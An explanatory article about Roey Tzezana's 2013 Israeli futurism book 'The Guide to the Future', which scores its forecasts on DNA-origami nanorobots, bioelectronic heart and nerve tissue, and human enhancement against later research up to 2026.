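# Roey Tzezana's "The Guide to the Future" (2013) and how its forecasts have fared

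## The book, its method and its reception in Israel

*The Guide to the Future* (Hebrew: *HaMadrikh la-Atid*) is a book about coming technologies by the Israeli futurist Roey Tzezana, whose surname also appears in English as Tsezana. It came out towards the end of 2013, and readers funded it through a crowdfunding campaign. VIAF's *Tzezana, Roey*, an entry in an international file of library author names, records a subtitle that means "the technological revolutions that will change our lives". The book is a popular work of futures studies, the academic study of possible and likely futures. In May 2013, the Israeli science site Hayadan ran an abridged chapter about machines small enough to work inside the human body. That excerpt seems to be the only substantial part of the text that is openly available, so most of what follows about Tzezana's reasoning comes from it.

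### The author

Tzezana studied biology and then nanotechnology at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, a biography published by an American group concerned with technological dangers, dates his first degree to 2005 and his doctorate to 2011. It also lists him as a graduate of Singularity University, a Californian school devoted to fast-moving technologies. According to Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Roey Tzezana*, he was a fellow of its Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security, lectured at the Technion and taught a course called "Breakthrough Technologies" at the Hebrew University. He researched new technologies and their effects on society in collaboration with the European Union, the Israeli government and private companies. He also wrote magazine columns and a blog, *Mada Acher* ("A Different Science").

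Tzezana has continued to work in forecasting since the book. Jio Institute's *Dr. Roey Tzezana* lists him at Tel Aviv University's Blavatnik Center, after earlier work at the AI company SparkBeyond and at the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs large prize competitions. At XPRIZE he led projects on extending human life. He now builds automated forecasting systems. A second book, *Rulers of the Future*, covers technology and the ties between wealth and government. Israeli newspapers still ask him for forecasts. *Will the High-Tech Worker Be a Plumber?* (Nevo Shafir, 2026), for example, reports that he expects AI to push people towards manual trades.

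### Interviews and reader funding

According to the note introducing the abridged chapter published on Hayadan, Tzezana spent dozens of hours over two years interviewing experts at technology companies, senior officials in government ministries and the wider Israeli economy, and university professors. If those two years ended in spring 2013, he began at about the time he finished his doctorate.

The money came through Headstart, an Israeli crowdfunding site. Hayadan linked to the campaign page and invited its readers to join in. The excerpt therefore served as a sample for possible buyers, so Tzezana had good reason to pick a vivid chapter, and it may well be bolder than the rest of the book. It also falls within the field of his doctorate, which makes it a poor guide to how carefully he handled subjects further from his training.

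The Lifeboat Foundation's biography says the campaign had "large success" but doesn't give the sum raised or the number of backers. Neither that biography nor the university's gives the book's publisher or page count.

### How the chapter builds a forecast

Tzezana opens by rejecting the familiar cyborg of science fiction, with cameras for eyes and cold robotic legs, as so far from effective that it is hard to believe it will ever come into use. Real cyborgs, he writes, will "look like me and you - but healthier", because the machines inside them will be almost entirely biological, some of them smaller than a bacterium. He is forecasting both that soft, biological machines will succeed and that bulky mechanical and electronic parts will fail, though a hurried reader could miss this because the passage is written as storytelling.

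Next he explains the science, assuming no prior knowledge. To convey the size of a nanometre, which is a billionth of a metre and the scale of molecules, he starts with a five-year-old child about one metre tall. A thousandth of that height is the length of a louse on the child's head. A tenth of the louse's length is the thickness of a hair, a tenth of that is the width of a human cell, and a tenth of the cell's width is the length of a bacterium. A thousandth of the bacterium's length is a nanometre.

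After establishing the scale, he turns to Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* made nanotechnology famous. Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could take other molecules apart and reassemble their atoms in any arrangement to make medicines, food or fuel. Tzezana considers this vision "on the verge of realization", since bacteria already produce the substances we want. This is the weakest step in the chapter. A microbe that makes insulin is useful, but Drexler's claim was about building more or less any molecule to order, which no bacterium does. By substituting the easier achievement for the harder one, Tzezana makes Drexler's vision look closer than it was.

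Tzezana then moves from history to the laboratory. He visits Ido Bachelet at Bar-Ilan University, who folds strands of DNA into what the book calls nanorobots, molecule-sized devices built to carry out a set action in the body. He also talks to Tal Dvir at Tel Aviv University, who grows heart tissue with electronics inside it. These passages are the liveliest, and more careful than the opening. Tzezana tells readers that Bachelet's devices had so far worked only in cell cultures, and that engineered tissue was a long way from use in patients.

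Both scientists then describe the future they hope for, without giving dates. Bachelet hopes for a daily capsule of nanorobots, and Dvir for prostheses for the brain. These hopes are easy to confuse with Tzezana's own predictions. Whoever wrote the short teaser above the excerpt did so, adding a prediction, absent from the chapter, that machines that detect infections and injuries inside the body will arrive "probably in the near future".

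Tzezana makes two predictions of his own at the end, under the heading "Summary and prediction". The modest one is that biological machines will help people fight a wide variety of diseases "in the coming decades", work better than any drug available in 2013, and have minimal side effects. He calls this "the trivial prediction", although it includes longer lives for billions of people.

Tzezana's bolder prediction is about enhancement, which means giving a healthy body new or stronger abilities. Programmable machines would become a natural part of the body. Some would break down alcohol in the blood, or produce it on demand. Others would store oxygen and release it when their owner is drowning, strengthen the muscles, make hormones, or switch genes on and off. Tzezana expects "many decades" to pass before people have such machines inside them, but he expects to see them "many years before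 the end of this century". He writes that even if he never injects them himself, his children or grandchildren will enjoy them.

The two predictions differ more in boldness than in date. "The coming decades" and "many decades" overlap, so a reader in 2050 could reasonably apply either label to the same event. Tzezana also gives no probabilities. He writes that there is "no doubt" about treatment, a prediction he finds trivial, and uses the same words about enhancement, which he says belongs to science fiction for now. He would have told readers much more by giving the first prediction, say, a 90 per cent chance and the second 40 per cent.

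### Inventors as forecasters

The chapter relies heavily on people predicting the success of their own inventions, and nobody in it doubts them. It includes no rival scientist, no doctor who would have to use the devices, no drug regulator, and no investor who had lost money on something similar. Tzezana also interviewed company experts and government officials for the book, but none of them speaks in this excerpt.

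Inventors can mislead a forecaster without being dishonest, because a large vision helps them win grants, students and a reputation. Their expertise is also limited. Someone who can fold DNA into a box can judge whether the box will open, but it takes other specialists to judge whether a factory can make it cheaply, whether the immune system will tolerate it and whether a trial will show a benefit to patients. Medical inventions often fail on those points. The choice of laboratories adds to the bias, because a writer looking for the next revolution visits those with a striking recent result and not those whose striking result of ten years earlier led nowhere. Forecasts based on such visits tend to be too optimistic and to predict advances too early, even if every scientist quoted is careful.

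Still, it is hard to see whom else Tzezana should have asked. In 2013 very few people had built a working device out of folded DNA, and a general expert on medicine would have had little basis for a forecast. The people developing a new technique learn of its results first, know which experiment comes next, and can explain how it works, which gives later readers something definite to check. Bachelet and Dvir both told Tzezana about planned work in animals, and those plans are far easier to check than anything in the closing summary. Tzezana's doctorate also helped him follow what the two men told him and report its limits.

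Tzezana bases his predictions on laboratory work and the inventor's hopes for it, without checking how often similar hopes have worked out or how long that took. Counting how many promising treatments get from cell cultures to patients would have been enough of a check. He allows for delay, putting enhancement "many decades" away, but he does not base that estimate on how long earlier medical inventions took.

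### Reception

Most accounts of the book's success come from people and institutions with ties to its author. According to Tzezana's biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, the book became a bestseller, went through three editions and was being translated into other languages. Writers and speakers usually supply such biographies themselves, and this one gives no sales figures. The claims may be true, and three editions would be plausible for a book that had paying readers from its first day. VIAF lists the English title *Guide to the future* beside the Hebrew one, but that does not prove a translation was published. Tel Aviv University, where Tzezana worked, credits the book with "widespread discourse and attention" but also gives no details.

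The university's Yuval Ne'eman Workshop (2014) also invited the public to an evening on 9 April 2014 in honour of two new books by its fellows, Tzezana's and Haim Assa's *When Marx and Nietzsche Met in Tahrir Square*. Tzezana was to chair the session on his book. The programme had four speakers: Yanki Margalit, an entrepreneur involved in the Israeli space venture SpaceIL; Erez Livneh, the founder of a nanomedicine company; and two bloggers, one who wrote about the science of food and one who wrote about critical thinking. Livneh's talk was billed as being about "singularity" in practice. Futurists use the word for a point at which technological change becomes too fast to follow. None of the four talks had a title critical of the book. The evening shows that Tzezana had standing in Israeli technology circles and that his colleagues were glad to celebrate with him, but it was not a review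 of the book.

*Roey Tzezana, Ph.D*, a profile on the longevity site Lifespan.io, quotes an Israeli finance minister who said of one of Tzezana's books "that every politician should read" it. The profile does not name the book, but *Rulers of the Future* seems more likely because it deals with wealth and government. Without better evidence, the praise should not count towards *The Guide to the Future*.

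The least polished reactions are the handful of comments under the Hayadan excerpt. They were unsolicited, but they date from before publication and respond to only one chapter, on a site for which Tzezana also writes. Hayadan's *futurology* page still carried his byline in 2024. One commenter applauded and said somebody should finally have translated Ray Kurzweil, the American futurist, into Hebrew. Another was reminded of an old film in which doctors shrink a submarine and its crew and inject them into a patient. A third pointed out that shrunken people would keep their full weight and drop through the patient's tissues to the floor.

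Only one commenter addressed the forecast itself, writing that human enhancement as the chapter describes it is tens of years away, if not many hundreds. The lower end of that range matches Tzezana's own "many decades", but Tzezana, unlike the commenter, rules out a wait beyond this century. The commenter gave no reasons, and Tzezana supported the date only by appealing to the current rate of scientific and technological progress.

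### Judging the forecasts

Four questions settle how such a forecast has fared: what the forecaster claimed, by when, what would count as fulfilment, and which verdict follows.

Only the statements Tzezana makes in his own voice count fully as his. Hopes that Bachelet or Dvir expressed are their own, even though Tzezana chose to print them. No assessment should rest on small points of wording, because the English text on Hayadan is a rough machine translation from the Hebrew that renders Bachelet's surname as "onion" in several places.

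The "when" is the forecast's horizon, the date or period by which something is supposed to happen. Tzezana's horizons are loose but usable. "In the coming decades", written in 2013, means at least two decades, so that prediction cannot be late before 2033. "Many years before the end of this century" means by about 2080 or 2090, depending on how one reads "many".

A forecast is fulfilled only when what it promised exists and is used as promised. It would be a mistake to count ordinary bacteria as Drexler's machines. Likewise, a cure in mice, however encouraging, does not fulfil a forecast about treating patients.

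There are five possible verdicts:

- Came true: people use the technology for the stated purpose, and the horizon was met or no horizon was given.
- Partly came true: a definite part of the claim holds and the rest does not, as when a device promised for many diseases treats only one by the due date.
- Failed: the horizon has passed and the thing has not happened.
- Not yet due: the horizon lies ahead. Partial progress does not change this verdict, though it can make the forecast look better or worse than it did in 2013.
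- Too vague to judge: the claim has no horizon, or no measure on which two fair-minded readers could agree.

Most of the inventors' hopes in the chapter have no time frame, so they can come true but can never be proved wrong. Tzezana's closing predictions do have time frames, and in that respect he took the greater risk.

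## DNA robots that treat disease

Tzezana's "trivial prediction" is that biological machines will treat many diseases better than the drugs of 2013, with minimal side effects. He also writes that researchers are already building tiny machines that can swim in the bloodstream and between cells, and repair the body. The same sentence appears in a Hebrew extract from the book, which Liat Noked Winder used in a chemistry worksheet for the Weizmann Institute, so it is not a translation error.

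Tzezana bases his case for machines on the idea that every disease begins and ends with molecules. Cholesterol builds up in the wall of an artery until it blocks the blood. In Krabbe's disease, a metabolic disorder, certain molecules collect in the nerves and disturb their signals. A surgeon can cut out a blockage but cannot pull trillions of harmful molecules out of individual cells, whereas billions of tiny tweezers perhaps could. Ordinary drugs also act on molecules, but they spread through much of the body, while a machine could stay inactive until it reached the right cell.

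Ido Bachelet takes this idea furthest. He hopes for a daily capsule of nanorobots that would find infections, injuries and hormonal imbalances and reduce any excess of harmful molecules.

### Folding DNA into a machine

When Drexler described his molecular machines in 1986, nobody knew how to make them. Ordinary tools are too coarse to shape something a few nanometres across. DNA origami avoids this problem because the parts assemble themselves.

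A strand of DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical units, called bases and labelled A, T, C and G. A binds to T, and C binds to G, so two strands with matching sequences stick together. *Towards a Bioelectronic Computer* credits Seeman with first suggesting that scientists could build small structures this way, and Rothemund with introducing DNA origami in 2006. In DNA origami, the designer mixes one long strand with many short ones, called staples. Each staple matches separate stretches of the long strand and pulls them together when it binds. The designer controls the final shape through the staples' sequences.

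The result is much less than Drexler had in mind. A folded DNA box carries a molecule that chemists or living cells have already made, and exposes it at a chosen moment. That could be very useful in medicine, but it would not make food or fuel.

### The Harvard barrel

Before moving to Bar-Ilan, Bachelet helped build such a box at Harvard. *A Logic-Gated Nanorobot for Targeted Transport of Molecular Payloads* (Douglas, Bachelet and Church, 2012) describes a six-sided barrel 35 nanometres wide and 45 nanometres long. About 22 of these barrels would fit end to end along the bacterium in Tzezana's size comparison, and more than 200 would fit across the cell. The long strand has 7,308 bases and comes from a virus that infects bacteria. The researchers add 196 staples, heat the mixture quickly and cool it slowly, and the strand folds into the barrel.

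The barrel has two halves, with hinges at the back and two locks at the front. Each lock is a short double strand of DNA. One strand is an aptamer, a piece of DNA that binds to a particular protein, and the other matches the aptamer only in part. When the barrel touches a cell carrying that protein, the aptamer separates from its partner and binds to the protein instead. Once both locks have separated, the barrel springs open and exposes the molecules attached to its inner wall. If the two locks have aptamers for different proteins, the barrel opens only on cells that carry both.

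Shorter locks responded faster and to less protein, but they also came open by themselves more often. The longest locks needed about a hundred times as much protein. Only 48 per cent of the barrels closed when they folded unaided. The team raised this to 97.5 per cent by adding two staples that held the front shut during folding and were removed afterwards. Each barrel had 12 attachment points but carried only three antibody fragments on average.

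To test the locks, the researchers made six versions with different lock pairs and mixed them with six lines of cancer cells for five hours. One lymphoma line opened none of the versions and one leukaemia line opened all of them. The other four lines opened only some, depending on the proteins they carried. The team also mixed leukaemia cells with healthy white blood cells, and found barrels attached to the wrong target in 0.6 per cent of the cells sampled.

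Finally, they loaded barrels with antibody fragments that other scientists had already shown to stop leukaemia cells from multiplying. The cells stopped growing, and higher doses had a stronger effect. Tzezana overstates this result when he writes that the devices killed the cancer cells immediately, since a cell that has stopped dividing may still be alive. He may have taken the stronger version from the publicity, in which Harvard's Wyss Institute said the technology could "potentially" make cancer cells self-destruct.

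### The cockroaches

When Tzezana visited, Bachelet was working on his next step, a test in living animals. He let Tzezana choose a cockroach from an aquarium, put it in a freezer for a few minutes to make it sleep, and injected about five millionths of a litre of liquid between its plates. About a year after the excerpt appeared, Amir, Ben-Ishay and colleagues (2014), with Bachelet as senior scientist, published the finished work as *Universal computing by DNA origami robots in a living animal*.

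The team wanted to show that barrels could control one another, so the experiment had less to do with treating disease than the scene in the book suggests. Some barrels carried the payload, an antibody that sticks to the cockroach's blood cells. Others carried a DNA key that opened the payload barrels, and still others carried clasps that forced them shut. The researchers could mix these types in different proportions to make the payload appear when two trigger proteins were both present, when at least one was, or when exactly one was. The "exactly one" rule worked only with ten closing barrels for every payload barrel. Several hours after each injection, the team collected 1,000 blood cells and checked which carried the payload. The results matched the design.

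However, the researchers had also injected the proteins that triggered the barrels, and the cockroaches had no disease. The experiment showed that DNA devices could work together inside an animal, which was new and difficult, but not that they could find an illness.

In the chapter, Bachelet says the drop of liquid could hold several million robots, but the doses in the scientific paper work out at between 60 billion and 1.8 trillion. *DNA nanobots coming to your bloodstream*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, puts billions of robots in a syringe, which is closer to the paper's figures. Either Bachelet used a far weaker dose for his visitor, or the figure was changed by mistake before it reached the English text.

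The choice of animal mattered a great deal, because cockroach blood has very little of the enzymes that cut up DNA, called nucleases, and the insect has only about two thirds of a millilitre of blood. Amir and colleagues estimated that a human would need about 10,000 times as many barrels, built from modified DNA that nucleases cannot easily cut. They called these "essentially technical issues" and expected solutions "in the very near future". This was optimistic, because much of the work of turning a laboratory device into a medicine is solving problems of this kind.

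### Tumours in mice

Another group, from Arizona State University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, took the next large step. It used folded DNA to shrink tumours in mice by cutting off their blood supply, as the university's *Cancer-fighting nanorobots programmed to seek and destroy tumors* (2018) describes. The devices carried thrombin, the enzyme that makes blood clot, and Fortune's *These DNA ‘Nanobots’ Could Help Kill Cancer* (2018) also attributed the effect to clotting in the tumour's blood vessels. A protein called nucleolin triggered the devices. According to a passage from the scientific paper in Compare the Cloud's *Tech of the Week #1*, an aptamer that binds nucleolin both directs the device to its target and opens it.

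The mouse experiment is much better evidence for Tzezana's forecast than the cockroach one, because mice are mammals, the tumours were real, and the devices lasted long enough in the blood to do some good. Because the devices attack the tumour's blood vessels, they also don't have to reach every cancer cell. But thrombin makes mistakes more dangerous. A barrel that releases an antibody fragment in the wrong place may do little harm, but thrombin released in a healthy vessel could start a clot in the heart or brain, so an error rate that looks small in a dish might be far too high for a patient.

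### The patient who was to recover within a month

By then Bachelet had publicly made a much bolder prediction. Foresight Institute's *Swarms of DNA nanorobots execute complex tasks in living animal* reports a talk he gave in October 2014 to the British Friends of Bar-Ilan University. He said that the nanobots could already identify the cells of 12 types of tumour, and that a patient with late-stage leukaemia would receive them. Doctors had given the patient six months to live, according to Lev-Ari's *DNA ‘cage’ holding a payload of drugs set to begin clinical trial* (2015). Bachelet said that, judging by his tests, "within a month that person is going to recover".

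The two papers he had published on the barrels gave no grounds for such confidence. He may have had better unpublished results, but even excellent results in animals would not justify telling an audience that a dying person will be well in a month.

It is unclear whether the patient ever received the injection. A recovery would have been one of the most famous results in cancer medicine, and Bachelet would have had strong reason to publicise it. Worth's *Ido Bachelet*, a short profile that credits him with pioneering medical nanorobotics, does not mention a recovery. Most likely, the treatment did not happen or did not work.

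According to the same profile, Bachelet founded a private research organisation called Augmanity after four years as an assistant professor. Much of his later work uses simpler molecules. *Discovery of tumoricidal DNA oligonucleotides by response-directed in vitro evolution*, by Mamet, Amir, Bachelet and colleagues, describes a way of evolving short DNA strands in the laboratory to act against disease. The patent database TREA lists applications from 2024 under his name from the company 1E Therapeutics, covering DNA strands that work as enzymes. Some of these target cell wall production, and bacteria have cell walls while human cells do not. The change was reasonable because a single short strand is far easier to make and test than a barrel with 196 staples. It also suggests that the barrel was not the quickest route to a medicine.

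### From the laboratory to a dose

Drugs made of short DNA strands have been tested in patients. Aummune (2024), a company in Tel Aviv, reported the first human trial of AM003, a DNA drug tailored to each patient and injected into the tumour. The 12 participants had cancers including those of the pancreas, ovary and lung, and two thirds had already had at least three courses of treatment. No side effect was serious enough to limit the dose. The disease stayed stable in three of the 11 patients whose response doctors could assess, and three of 13 injected tumours shrank by at least 40 per cent. A small trial without a comparison group can show that a drug is tolerable, but these results do not establish that it works. The company planned a second trial combining AM003 with another immune treatment. *Aptamer based immunotherapy*, a 2025 review, lists AM003 alongside AON-D21, an aptamer in a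 mid-stage trial for lung cancer.

Regulators had approved an aptamer long before Tzezana wrote. *Targeted Strategies for Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* dates the US approval of pegaptanib, a treatment for an eye disease that damages central vision, to 2004. The drug is a strand of 28 units that blocks a signal for blood-vessel growth. It is roughly equivalent to one of the barrel's locks without the barrel, because it binds to its target wherever the two meet and has nothing to open or release.

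Folded devices are harder to turn into drugs. Short aptamers usually last from minutes to a few hours in the body, according to *DNA Aptamers*, a 2026 review, partly because the kidneys quickly remove molecules lighter than about 30 kilodaltons. A barrel weighs nearly 5,000 kilodaltons, so removal by the kidneys is not its main problem, but enzymes called nucleases can still cut it and the immune system can still attack it. Researchers have tried coating DNA devices in lipid, a fatty material, to protect them from the immune system, according to the Foresight Institute.

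The dose is another difficulty. Multiplying the cockroach doses by 10,000 gives between about 5 and 150 milligrams of folded DNA for one person. That is a modest weight for a drug, but it contains so many barrels that even if 97.5 per cent of them closed properly, the smallest dose would include some 15 trillion that had not. A manufacturer would have to remove those or prove them harmless in every batch. *Towards a Bioelectronic Computer* notes that biotechnological methods can now produce DNA origami on a large scale, which should help with cost, but quality control is a separate problem.

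Laboratory work on the devices continues. Yi, Chen and Li (2026), in *A general and scalable DNA nano-chip with a fully localized architecture*, fixed several layers of DNA logic to a single folded structure and used it to make living cells self-destruct. The barrels used in cockroaches had to meet by chance, and putting all the parts on one structure removes that weakness. This is an improvement, but a test in cells is little evidence of how a device would work in a patient's blood.

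### Engineered immune cells

The strongest support for Tzezana's forecast may come from a treatment he does not mention in the chapter. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take immune cells from a patient's blood, genetically alter them to attack the cancer, and return them to the patient. In the same month that Bachelet announced his leukaemia patient, Genetic Literacy Project's *Cancer cure?* (2014) reported complete remissions in 27 of 30 leukaemia patients for whom all conventional treatments had failed. Nineteen were still in remission between two and 24 months later, and seven had relapsed. The Weizmann Institute of Science wrote in 2026 that the approach had transformed the treatment of blood cancers, and its researchers are now testing it against Alzheimer's disease in mice.

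The altered immune cells used in CAR-T therapy fit Tzezana's description of biological machines fairly well. He writes that the machines will be almost entirely biological, that only some will be smaller than a cell, and that the most advanced may deserve to be called living machines. But he explains treatment in terms of nanotechnology and folded DNA, so a reader in 2013 would have expected tiny devices in a syringe. CAR-T is therefore at most a partial success for his forecast, because he did not foresee it.

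### Verdicts

The chapter's central claim is that biological machines will help against a wide variety of diseases in "the coming decades". That period runs until at least 2033, so the forecast is not yet due. Progress with folded DNA has been slower than the chapter suggested. Engineered cells already help against some blood cancers, but even if they count as biological machines, that is still a narrow range of diseases.

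The forecast that the machines will work better than any drug available in 2013 is not yet due either, but it can be checked one disease at a time. CAR-T did well in patients for whom the older drugs had failed. Folded DNA has shrunk tumours in mice, but that does not show it would work better than an existing drug in people.

"Minimal side effects" is too vague to judge. The Signals Blog describes a study that put the risk of a second cancer after CAR-T treatment at 6.5 per cent over three years. Someone with otherwise fatal leukaemia might call that minimal, but hardly anyone would accept it in a treatment for high blood pressure. Tzezana's remark about extending billions of lives is also too vague, because he writes only that the machines "can" do so.

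Tzezana was wrong to say that machines able to repair the body from within the bloodstream were already under construction in 2013. Bachelet's devices had worked only in cell cultures, as Tzezana reports a few pages later. Nor was Drexler's vision "on the verge of realization" in any ordinary sense of the phrase, because 13 years later the folded devices still deliver ready-made molecules and do not build new ones.

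Bachelet's forecast of a daily capsule has no date and is too vague to judge. The capsule would have to get the DNA through the digestive system, a problem the cockroach injections avoided. His more modest plan, to show the robots working inside a living cockroach, succeeded within about a year.

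## Tissues with electronics and enhanced bodies

Tal Dvir, the other scientist in the chapter, also had plans involving animals. He worked in the United States on what the book calls cyborg tissue, which is living cells grown together with electronics, then opened his laboratory at Tel Aviv University in 2011. Dvir wanted to repair damaged organs with new tissue that doctors could monitor and control, unlike Bachelet's devices, which were meant to travel through the body. Tzezana expects such tissue to regulate the heart rate of elderly people. Dvir's hopes for the brain and the chapter's closing forecast about healthy bodies are more ambitious.

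### How the tissue takes readings

A heart attack leaves a scar that neither contracts nor carries electrical signals properly. Tissue engineers hope to patch it with heart cells grown on a scaffold, a three-dimensional mesh that gives the cells shape and support. But electrodes on the surface of a thick patch reveal little about the cells deep inside it.

In *Macroporous nanowire nanoelectronic scaffolds for synthetic tissues* (2012), Tian, Liu and colleagues built the sensors into the scaffold. Dvir was one of the paper's three joint first authors. Each sensor is a silicon wire, about 80 nanometres thick in one version, that works as a transistor. The voltage at its surface changes how easily current flows through it, so the current jumps when a neighbouring heart cell fires. The team wanted sensors smaller than a cell, and chose transistors because metal electrodes give a poorer signal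 as they shrink.

To build the scaffold, the researchers laid the silicon wires on a thin layer of epoxy above a layer of nickel. They added metal wiring, covered it with more epoxy and dissolved the nickel. This left a flexible mesh 3.5 centimetres long, 1.5 centimetres wide and about two thousandths of a millimetre thick, with 60 sensors. Rolling it up changed the sensors' sensitivity by less than 7 per cent. The researchers then combined the mesh with ordinary scaffold materials, such as collagen, and added the cells.

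In heart tissue grown from the cells of newborn rats, a sensor about a fifth of a millimetre below the surface detected a regular beat about once per second. Noradrenaline, which speeds up the heart, doubled the rate. Four sensors up to 6.8 millimetres apart recorded the same beat precisely enough to compare its timing at each point to within a thousandth of a second. The researchers also grew nerve cells from rat embryos on the scaffold, and rolled human artery muscle into a tube whose outer sensors detected changes in acidity. The electronics had little effect on the survival of the heart and nerve cells over two to three weeks.

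In the 2012 experiments, the team did not stimulate the tissue electrically or implant it. Tian and colleagues listed stimulators as a future addition and wrote that implantation would require "substantial future work". Dvir told Tzezana that his next step was to implant such tissue in animals that had had a heart attack, watch the heart's activity and create a "biological pacemaker" around the scar. That plan also required electrical stimulation.

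### From reading to pacing

Dvir's group added stimulation within three years of the book. Feiner, Engel and colleagues (2016), in *Engineered hybrid cardiac patches with multifunctional electronics for online monitoring*, describe a heart patch that records its cells' activity and can stimulate them to contract together. Some electrodes have a polymer coating that releases drugs on command. The patch has 32 electrodes, according to *Novel Nano-Materials and Nano-Fabrication Techniques for Flexible Electronic Systems*, a 2018 review. In Medical Xpress' *Cyborg cardiac patch may treat the diseased heart* (2016), Dvir called the patch a breakthrough but warned that putting it into practice "may take some time".

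The next advance was to print the tissue and its electronics together. Asulin, Michael and colleagues did this in *One‐Step 3D Printing of Heart Patches with Built‐In Electronics for Performance Regulation* (2021), using separate inks for the cells, conductors and insulation.

In October 2026 the group moved from a patch to a whole heart the size of a rat's. In *Engineering a Bioelectronic Hybrid Heart with Integrated Sensing and Electrical Modulation*, Cabilly, Oved and colleagues (2026) washed the cells out of a dead rat's heart, leaving a translucent scaffold with its chambers and blood vessels intact. They injected 15 million human heart muscle cells, made from stem cells, into the scaffold's walls. Then they printed an outer layer containing another 20 million cells, laid a mesh of electrodes on it and wrapped it around the heart.

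After 14 days the electrodes could record from the tissue and pace it. Without stimulation, the hearts beat about 39 times a minute, with activity starting in several places at once. Stimulation through selected electrodes made the surrounding tissue beat 60 or 120 times a minute. The researchers confirmed this by filming the calcium that enters heart cells when they are active, so the evidence did not come from the electrodes alone.

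However, this heart cannot pump blood. Cabilly and colleagues write that it needs more mature cells, working blood vessels and chambers that contract in coordination, and that it must grow much larger than a rat's heart. They suggest pig hearts as an intermediate step. Its durability is also uncertain. The team stretched the bare mesh 1,000 times without damaging it, but a human heart beats that often in about a quarter of an hour. The finished tissue beat for several days without its layers separating.

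### Recording from a living heart

Harvard researchers came closest to Dvir's animal plan. According to HospiMedica's *Soft cyborg cardiac patches improve stem cell heart repair*, they grew human heart muscle cells with a soft electronic mesh inside and implanted them in living hearts. *Flexible nanoelectronics reveal arrhythmogenesis in transplanted human cardiomyocytes* (2025) reports that sensors in rats detected fibrillation, or fast, disorganised firing, in the transplanted cells while the heart around them kept beating. An injected material that forms tiny fibres greatly reduced the cells' tendency to fire by themselves.

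This is good evidence for the monitoring part of the forecast. New heart cells can cause a dangerous rhythm, and sensors inside the graft detected one. But the rats were bred to have weakened immune systems, so the experiment could not show how an ordinary body would react to the graft. It was also designed to monitor the cells and make them safer, not to pace a scar. Dvir's plan therefore partly came true, 12 years after the chapter appeared and in another laboratory.

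Tzezana's own forecast is that tissue with electronics will monitor and regulate the heart rate of elderly people. Ordinary pacemakers already did this in 2013, so the forecast should count as fulfilled only if engineered tissue does it. *Recent Progress of Soft and Bioactive Materials in Flexible Bioelectronics*, a 2025 review, puts the history of pacemakers at over 60 years and lists their weaknesses: stiff electrodes can break, come loose or cause infection, and the power supply runs down. Engineered tissue would have to avoid some of these problems, or add working muscle, to be worth using instead. Tzezana gives no separate date for this forecast, but if it belongs with the treatments he expects "in the coming decades", it is not yet due.

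### A spinal cord before a heart

The first of Dvir's engineered tissues to reach a patient may be a piece of spinal cord. Matricelf, a company where he is chief scientist, makes stem cells from the patient's blood and grows them in a gel made from the patient's own tissue. After a month, they form a three-dimensional tissue full of nerve cells that transmit electrical signals, Dvir said in Ynetnews' *Blue-and-white breakthrough*. Surgeons would place it where the cord was injured.

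The first operation has already been delayed. In 2025, American Friends of Tel Aviv University announced in *Surgeons to implant spinal cord bioengineered at TAU* that surgeons would "soon" operate on a paralysed patient. Israel's health ministry had given preliminary approval to treat eight people under compassionate use, which allows patients to receive an unproven treatment outside an ordinary trial. According to Tel Aviv University's *Engineered Spinal Cord Moves One Step Closer to Human Implantation* (2026), a hospital was only then preparing to look for suitable patients. Matricelf hopes to treat the first patient in the first half of 2027 but still needs final approval.

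The animal results are promising, although the company's latest figures are less dramatic than Dvir's earlier description. He told Ynetnews that more than 80 per cent of animals with old injuries "regained the ability to walk perfectly". Matricelf (2026) reports that 63 per cent of treated animals gained at least five points on a movement scale, compared with 11.5 per cent of untreated ones. The two figures measure different things, but the second is the better guide because it includes a comparison group.

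None of these accounts of the implant mentions electronics. A successful operation would show that Dvir can grow nerve tissue that works in a person, a large part of what his other forecasts require, but it would not show that doctors can monitor or control that tissue from outside.

### Prostheses for the brain

Dvir told Tzezana that it would one day be possible to make "prostheses for the brain", each a three-dimensional network of nerve cells that doctors could control and stimulate. Such a prosthesis would need both new nerve cells and electronics to direct them.

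Some people now have electronics in their brains, but these devices work with existing brain cells. Deep brain stimulators, which surgeons were fitting for Parkinson's disease long before 2013, send pulses through thin wires to particular regions. Elon Musk's company Neuralink places electrodes in the outer part of the brain and uses their readings to let paralysed people control a computer. Tzezana has written on Hayadan that a chip like Neuralink's could, if implanted correctly, save patients with severe brain diseases that no longer respond to drugs.

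The difference matters most when part of the brain has died, for instance after a stroke. An electrode cannot revive dead cells, although it may help by stimulating healthy ones or bypassing the damage. Dvir's prosthesis would replace the dead cells, but the new cells would have to form the right connections with the old ones. Electrodes largely avoid this problem, which is probably why they reached patients first.

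Brain implants therefore do not fulfil Dvir's forecast, which he made when deep brain stimulators were already in use. They also count against Tzezana's claim that the machines of the future will be almost entirely biological, because those in use are made of metal, plastic and silicon.

Laboratory work on Dvir's route continues. In 2022, Jia Liu, another joint first author of the 2012 paper, reported growing human brain organoids with sensors inside. Organoids are small pieces of tissue, grown from stem cells, that copy some features of an organ. Liu called the result the first long-term, stable, three-dimensional electrical map of such tissue as it develops (Harvard SEAS, 2022). His laboratory, the Jia Liu Group, also wants to use the organoids for computing and announced an American government grant for that work in November 2024. These experiments combine human nerve cells and electronics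 much as Dvir imagined, but in a dish. Dvir gave no date, so his forecast is too vague to judge.

### Machines in healthy people

Tzezana moves from treatment to enhancement while discussing Dvir's tissue. He writes that the electronics that steady an old person's heart could also speed up a soldier's heart in battle or slow it down for sleep. Conducting fibres could exercise the muscles of someone sitting in an office and prompt glands to release sex hormones or growth hormone. By the end of the chapter, he describes a person who is immune to disease and can withstand heat, cold and a short lack of oxygen.

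Tzezana has "no doubt" that all this will arrive many years before 2100, so the forecast is not due until at least 2080. It will be hard to score because he does not say how many of the abilities must exist or how many people must have them. A fair minimum would be that healthy people ordinarily use a programmable machine inside the body that provides one of the listed abilities.

Some of the abilities are much harder to achieve than they sound. A resting adult uses about a quarter of a litre of oxygen a minute, so giving a drowning person three extra minutes would take at least three quarters of a litre. All the blood in the body carries only about a litre. The body breaks down alcohol by converting it first into acetaldehyde, which is more poisonous, and then into something harmless, so a machine that sped up only the first step would make its owner ill. Making the alcohol in one small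 drink, about 10 grams, takes about 20 grams of sugar, and the blood holds only about 5 grams of sugar at a time.

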